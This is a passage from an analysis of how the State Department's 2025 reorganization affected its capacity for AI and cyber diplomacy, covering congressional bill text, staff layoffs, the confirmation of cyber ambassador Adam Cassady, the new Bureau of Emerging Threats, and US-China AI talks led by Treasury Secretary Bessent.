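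Section 5206 of the bill would also have changed the reporting line of the Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who handles the department's internal use of AI. This official would have reported directly to the Deputy Secretary for Management and Resources, the job Rigas held. Risch and Shaheen were therefore willing to set a technology official's place in the hierarchy by law, but they did not do so for the cyber ambassador, whom Rubio had just moved down a level.

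Other sections did respond to the administration's cuts. The department had closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, and section 5401 would require it to report on how it had preserved the ability to do that work and to produce a new strategy, with the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy in charge. Congress could similarly have asked the department to report on its remaining capacity for cyber diplomacy and to name an official responsible for using it, without reversing the reorganization.

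Section 5209 took up part of the Democrats' workforce bill. It would require 30 days' notice, consultation and a briefing before any "significant change" to the Foreign Affairs Manual. It defines such changes to include staff reductions of more than 10 people in a bureau or 25 across the department. These thresholds are low, and Risch's support made this a bipartisan demand for more warning. But the wording would let the department argue that a layoff triggers the rule only if it also changes the manual.

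The Senate ordered the proposal to lie on the table, which kept it available for later action without adopting it. The text is therefore good evidence of what the committee's two leaders could agree to propose, but it does not by itself show what became law.

Using the defense bill also limited what senators could attempt. The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a magazine for diplomats, explained that attaching State Department provisions to that bill gives other committees a say over them and tends to narrow their scope. A fight over Rubio's organization chart might have endangered the less controversial sections. Still, Congress had passed the cyber bureau's own statute as part of a defense bill in 2022, so the use of a defense bill does not by itself explain why the 2025 text left the bureau out.

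### Energy and AI in 2026

The committee was willing to legislate on energy diplomacy after Rubio had reorganized the office responsible for it. His plan abolished the Bureau of Energy Resources and moved its work into the economic bureau, The Foreign Service Journal reported. In June 2026 the committee approved a bill on an energy office at the department.

There is no sign of a comparable Senate bill to restore the cyber bureau. Such a bill could have been short because section 9502 already set out the ambassador's post and duties. Congress would mainly have needed to put the three security offices and the digital freedom office back under the ambassador's authority.

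Senators remained interested in AI. At the June 2 budget hearing, Ricketts asked Rubio about export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to PBS's *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'* (2026). Rubio answered that the United States led the world in AI but could lose that lead. Committee Democrats had also opened their March report with chip exports. The Commerce Department writes the rules for those exports, which may help explain why senators of both parties cared a great deal about AI but paid little attention to which State Department bureau negotiates on it.

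## Capacity for AI diplomacy after the reorganization

Outsiders can judge the State Department's capacity for AI diplomacy by its specialists, its leaders, their legal powers and access to senior officials, and the agreements they reach. After the reorganization, the department had fewer specialists, and the post of cyber ambassador stayed vacant until August 2026. The post kept its legal powers, and the department's economic side made progress on AI supply chains. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than a diplomat, led the AI talks with China. Budget cuts, slow nominations and White House policy explain some of these results, and would have done so even if the reorganization had not split the cyber bureau.

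### Layoffs in the technology offices

The layoffs of July 11, 2025 affected both offices that had handled AI diplomacy. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the department fired between nine and eleven people in the cyber bureau and all five civil servants in the emerging-technology envoy's office. The department gave no numbers in its reply.

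The cyber bureau lost five of the eight people who worked on bilateral and regional affairs, including their director, and two from its strategy office. The department also dismissed Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary for international cyberspace security, although she could still appeal. Later that month, it reassigned Jennifer Bachus, the career diplomat who was the bureau's acting head.

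The envoy's office was much smaller, but its losses mattered more for AI. Rubio's plan moved the office's functions to the cyber bureau, which had expected to take in staff from the closing technology offices. According to the CyberScoop opinion article *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives*, the department fired quantum and AI experts instead. The cyber bureau therefore took on the work without many of the people who knew how to do it. Some Foreign Service officers remained in the envoy's office, at least at first, but they normally change jobs every few years, so such an office depends on its civil servants for continuity.

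The reorganization caused these losses directly by abolishing the jobs. Other cyber bureau staff had already accepted deferred resignation or early retirement, which the administration was offering across the government, and they might have left whatever happened to the bureau.

The split and cuts to foreign aid both hurt the bureau's aid work. The bureau had built a system that could send experts to a country under cyberattack in as little as two days. After the split, the team that managed the aid stayed in the cyber bureau, while the specialists in responding to attacks moved to the Bureau of Emerging Threats. One of Cybersecurity Dive's sources doubted that the system would still work well with its support staff divided. Even a unified bureau might have had little aid to send, because the administration had frozen foreign aid and closed USAID, and Congress had agreed to cancel billions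 of dollars in aid.

Another source told Cybersecurity Dive that work had "ground to a halt." That may have been true in the weeks after the layoffs, but it is weak evidence about the department a year later. In August 2026, Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* still described the staff as reduced but gave no headcount.

### More than 18 months without an ambassador

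Nathaniel Fick left the ambassador's post in January 2025. President Trump nominated Adam Cassady to replace him on March 2, 2026, and the Senate confirmed Cassady on August 7. Cassady came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, and had earlier worked at the Federal Communications Commission.

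The White House was responsible for most of the delay, since it took more than 13 months to choose a nominee and the Senate took about five months to confirm him. The reorganization did not cause the vacancy but made it more damaging, because the bureau had no Senate-confirmed leader to argue for keeping its staff and subjects while the department was dividing them among three under secretaries.

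The final vote was 51 to 47, but it covered more than 70 nominees at once, as Matishak (2026) reported in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*. It is therefore weak evidence of what senators thought of Cassady or the cyber bureau. Better evidence is the committee's vote in April, which approved him 17 to 5, with Shaheen in favor and five other Democrats against.

Both Nextgov and Matishak noted that it was unclear how much authority Cassady would have after the reorganization.

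### What the committee asked Cassady

Cassady appeared before the committee on April 16, 2026, with four other nominees. Risch told him that the reorganization had given the bureau an "expanded science and tech mission," according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations* (2026). Risch expected him to play a major part in the AI Action Plan, which is the administration's AI strategy, and in the Tech Prosperity Deals, a set of technology agreements with allies.

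Matishak reports in *Trump's cyber ambassador nominee advances to full Senate vote* that senators asked Cassady only one question aloud. Shaheen asked whether the United States should let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Cassady said the administration was balancing prosperity against national security and that he did not yet have a strong view, partly because he had not received classified briefings. Shaheen replied that the chips would give China's industry a "real jumpstart."

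The written questions after the hearing dealt much more directly with the bureau. Shaheen had not mentioned it in her July 2025 speech on the reorganization, but she now wrote that the department had split it across several offices and that the Bureau of Emerging Threats had absorbed much of its talent. She quoted the statute that makes the ambassador the department's principal cyberspace policy official and asked Cassady to follow it. He replied with a one-sentence promise to do so and did not explain how he would lead on cyber policy when the main cybersecurity staff worked for someone else.

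Risch asked how Cassady would combine the bureau's original cyber duties with its new work on science and technology. Cassady answered that bringing in science and technology had increased collaboration and reduced overlap. His answer supports the department's case for merging the smaller technology offices into the bureau, but he was a nominee defending his future employer, and he gave no examples. He also did not say what would happen to the cyber duties, which was the harder part of the question.

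He was more specific about technical standards, saying the bureau was leading American preparations for the 2027 World Radio Conference in Shanghai and increasing American representation in bodies that set telecommunications and engineering standards. He said it was also working with the American National Standards Institute, which represents the United States in two major international standards organizations, on committees covering emerging technologies. This work is useful for AI diplomacy because companies in many countries build their products to these standards. It also draws on the communications policy staff who stayed in the bureau.

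David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked how Cassady would resist the European Union's AI Act, which also applies to American companies doing business in Europe. Cassady said he would consistently press the EU to avoid excessive regulation and would encourage allies to follow the American approach. Under Fick, the bureau had sought shared approaches with Europe. The change owes more to White House policy than to the reorganization, because an undivided bureau would have received the same instructions.

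### Powers on paper

In November 2025, nine months before Cassady took office, the department published a notice delegating some of the secretary's powers to the cyber ambassador. PRIA's *Delegation of Authority; Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2025), a summary by a service that tracks federal rules, lists powers to approve submarine cables, secure technology supply chains, and protect Americans' data from foreign threats.

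The ambassador already had at least two of these powers, so the gain is smaller than it looks. In the State Department's *Delegation of Authority Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2023), Blinken gave the post authority over cable approvals and over the department's role in a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains, along with a part in advising the committee that reviews foreign ownership of American telecommunications companies. Only the data protection power appears to be new.

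The 2025 notice suggests that Rubio left the ambassador with more than trade promotion. The ambassador lost the security offices but kept some security responsibilities, since a decision on a submarine cable can depend on the risk of foreign spying. But neither the 2023 order nor PRIA's summary of the notice lists AI, so the ambassador's influence over AI diplomacy depends mainly on what the secretary assigns and how well the bureau works with others.

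### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

The department formally launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026, almost a year after Rubio announced it. The bureau has five offices, which cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security, and threat assessment, according to the ABC News story *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*, carried by The Pulse of NH. Officials said the bureau would focus on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, and foreign terrorist groups.

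The bureau's work on AI concerns misuse. Tommy Pigott, a department spokesman, said the bureau would deal with current and future threats from "the misuse of disruptive technology like AI and quantum." Its leader, Anny Vu, is a career diplomat who had recently run the American embassy in China as chargé d'affaires. She knows the Chinese government, which matters more to the bureau's work than any other, and she was in place months before the cyber bureau had an ambassador.

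Supporters see a good reason to put this work under Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* that the government was now treating cyber, AI and space as part of the same strategic discussion as nuclear and conventional weapons, which he called "the right instinct." If AI becomes a subject for arms control, the officials who negotiate limits on other weapons could apply the same skills to it.

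Krell also warned that the bureau would need enough resources and would have to move faster than the State Department usually does. At the launch, the department had not disclosed the bureau's budget or staffing, or how it would work with the other agencies responsible for cybersecurity. Much of the bureau came from existing offices, so without staff numbers it is impossible to tell how much of its capacity was new.

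The launch clarified how responsibility for AI is divided, which the May 2025 plan had left open. The Bureau of Emerging Threats handles harmful uses of AI, while Cassady told Shaheen that his bureau leads on critical and emerging technologies. This division works well enough for a case like Iranian hackers using AI or a complaint about European regulation.

The new structure works less well for the safety of the most advanced models, where the overlap in the original plan remains. Painter told Cybersecurity Dive that other governments had liked having a "one-stop shop" at the department. They now have to deal with at least two offices on AI safety.

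### Helberg and the AI supply chain

The department's work on supply chains is the best evidence for its side. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary for Economic Growth, leads Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centers that AI depends on. Japan, South Korea and other governments signed its founding declaration in December 2025.

Helberg also helped convene a 54-nation meeting on critical minerals in 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee Opens Hearing on Commercial Diplomacy, Urges State Department Reforms* (2026), a machine-written summary of a House hearing. AI chips and the equipment around them require many of these minerals, and China dominates the processing of several.

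Helberg's work is meant to make the United States and its allies less dependent on China, which shows that the economic side of the department can handle security concerns. His work also makes Cassady's position under him more useful, because Cassady can bring his bureau's knowledge of telecommunications networks, data centers and technical standards directly to the official leading the supply-chain talks.

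It is harder to show that the reorganization made these agreements possible. The Under Secretary for Economic Growth was responsible for trade, energy and economic policy before 2025, so Helberg could have pursued Pax Silica without taking over the cyber bureau. The administration also made economic competition with China a priority across the government, which probably helped him more than the new reporting line did. The agreements cover minerals and chips but not other parts of AI diplomacy, such as how to test dangerous models or what governments should do when an AI system causes an international incident.

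### Who negotiates with China

Those subjects came up in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Bessent led the American side. Before a round of trade talks in New York, he told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that he was open to discussing shared risks. He expected to cover closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A senior official said Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, were already "the point guys on China."

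The two men met Vice Premier He Lifeng on September 20, and the delegations discussed AI along with trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington and approved a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using the administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

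Bessent also set out the dialogue's aims before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November. He said the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Other departments had also taken on AI diplomacy that year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led AI discussions at a Group of 20 meeting in North Carolina. Bessent was one of the few cabinet members beside Trump at a Group of Seven press conference where officials and AI executives discussed global AI standards. Curi and Caputo mention no State Department role in these efforts, though its diplomats may have helped prepare them.

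The department had a more visible role in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. Seth Center and a White House official led the American delegation. Center was then the acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Rubio later abolished his office.

This comparison only partly supports the critics. The 2026 talks were part of a wider trade negotiation that Bessent and Greer were already running, and Trump could have chosen them even if the envoy's office had still existed. No ambassador outranks a cabinet secretary, wherever the cyber bureau is placed. Cassady had also been in office for only six weeks when the New York talks took place.

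The reorganization probably made more difference to the help the department could offer Bessent. A dialogue on testing models and reporting incidents needs specialists who understand both the technology and the Chinese government. The department had lost some of those specialists and divided the rest between Cassady, who reports to Helberg, and Vu, who reports to DiNanno.
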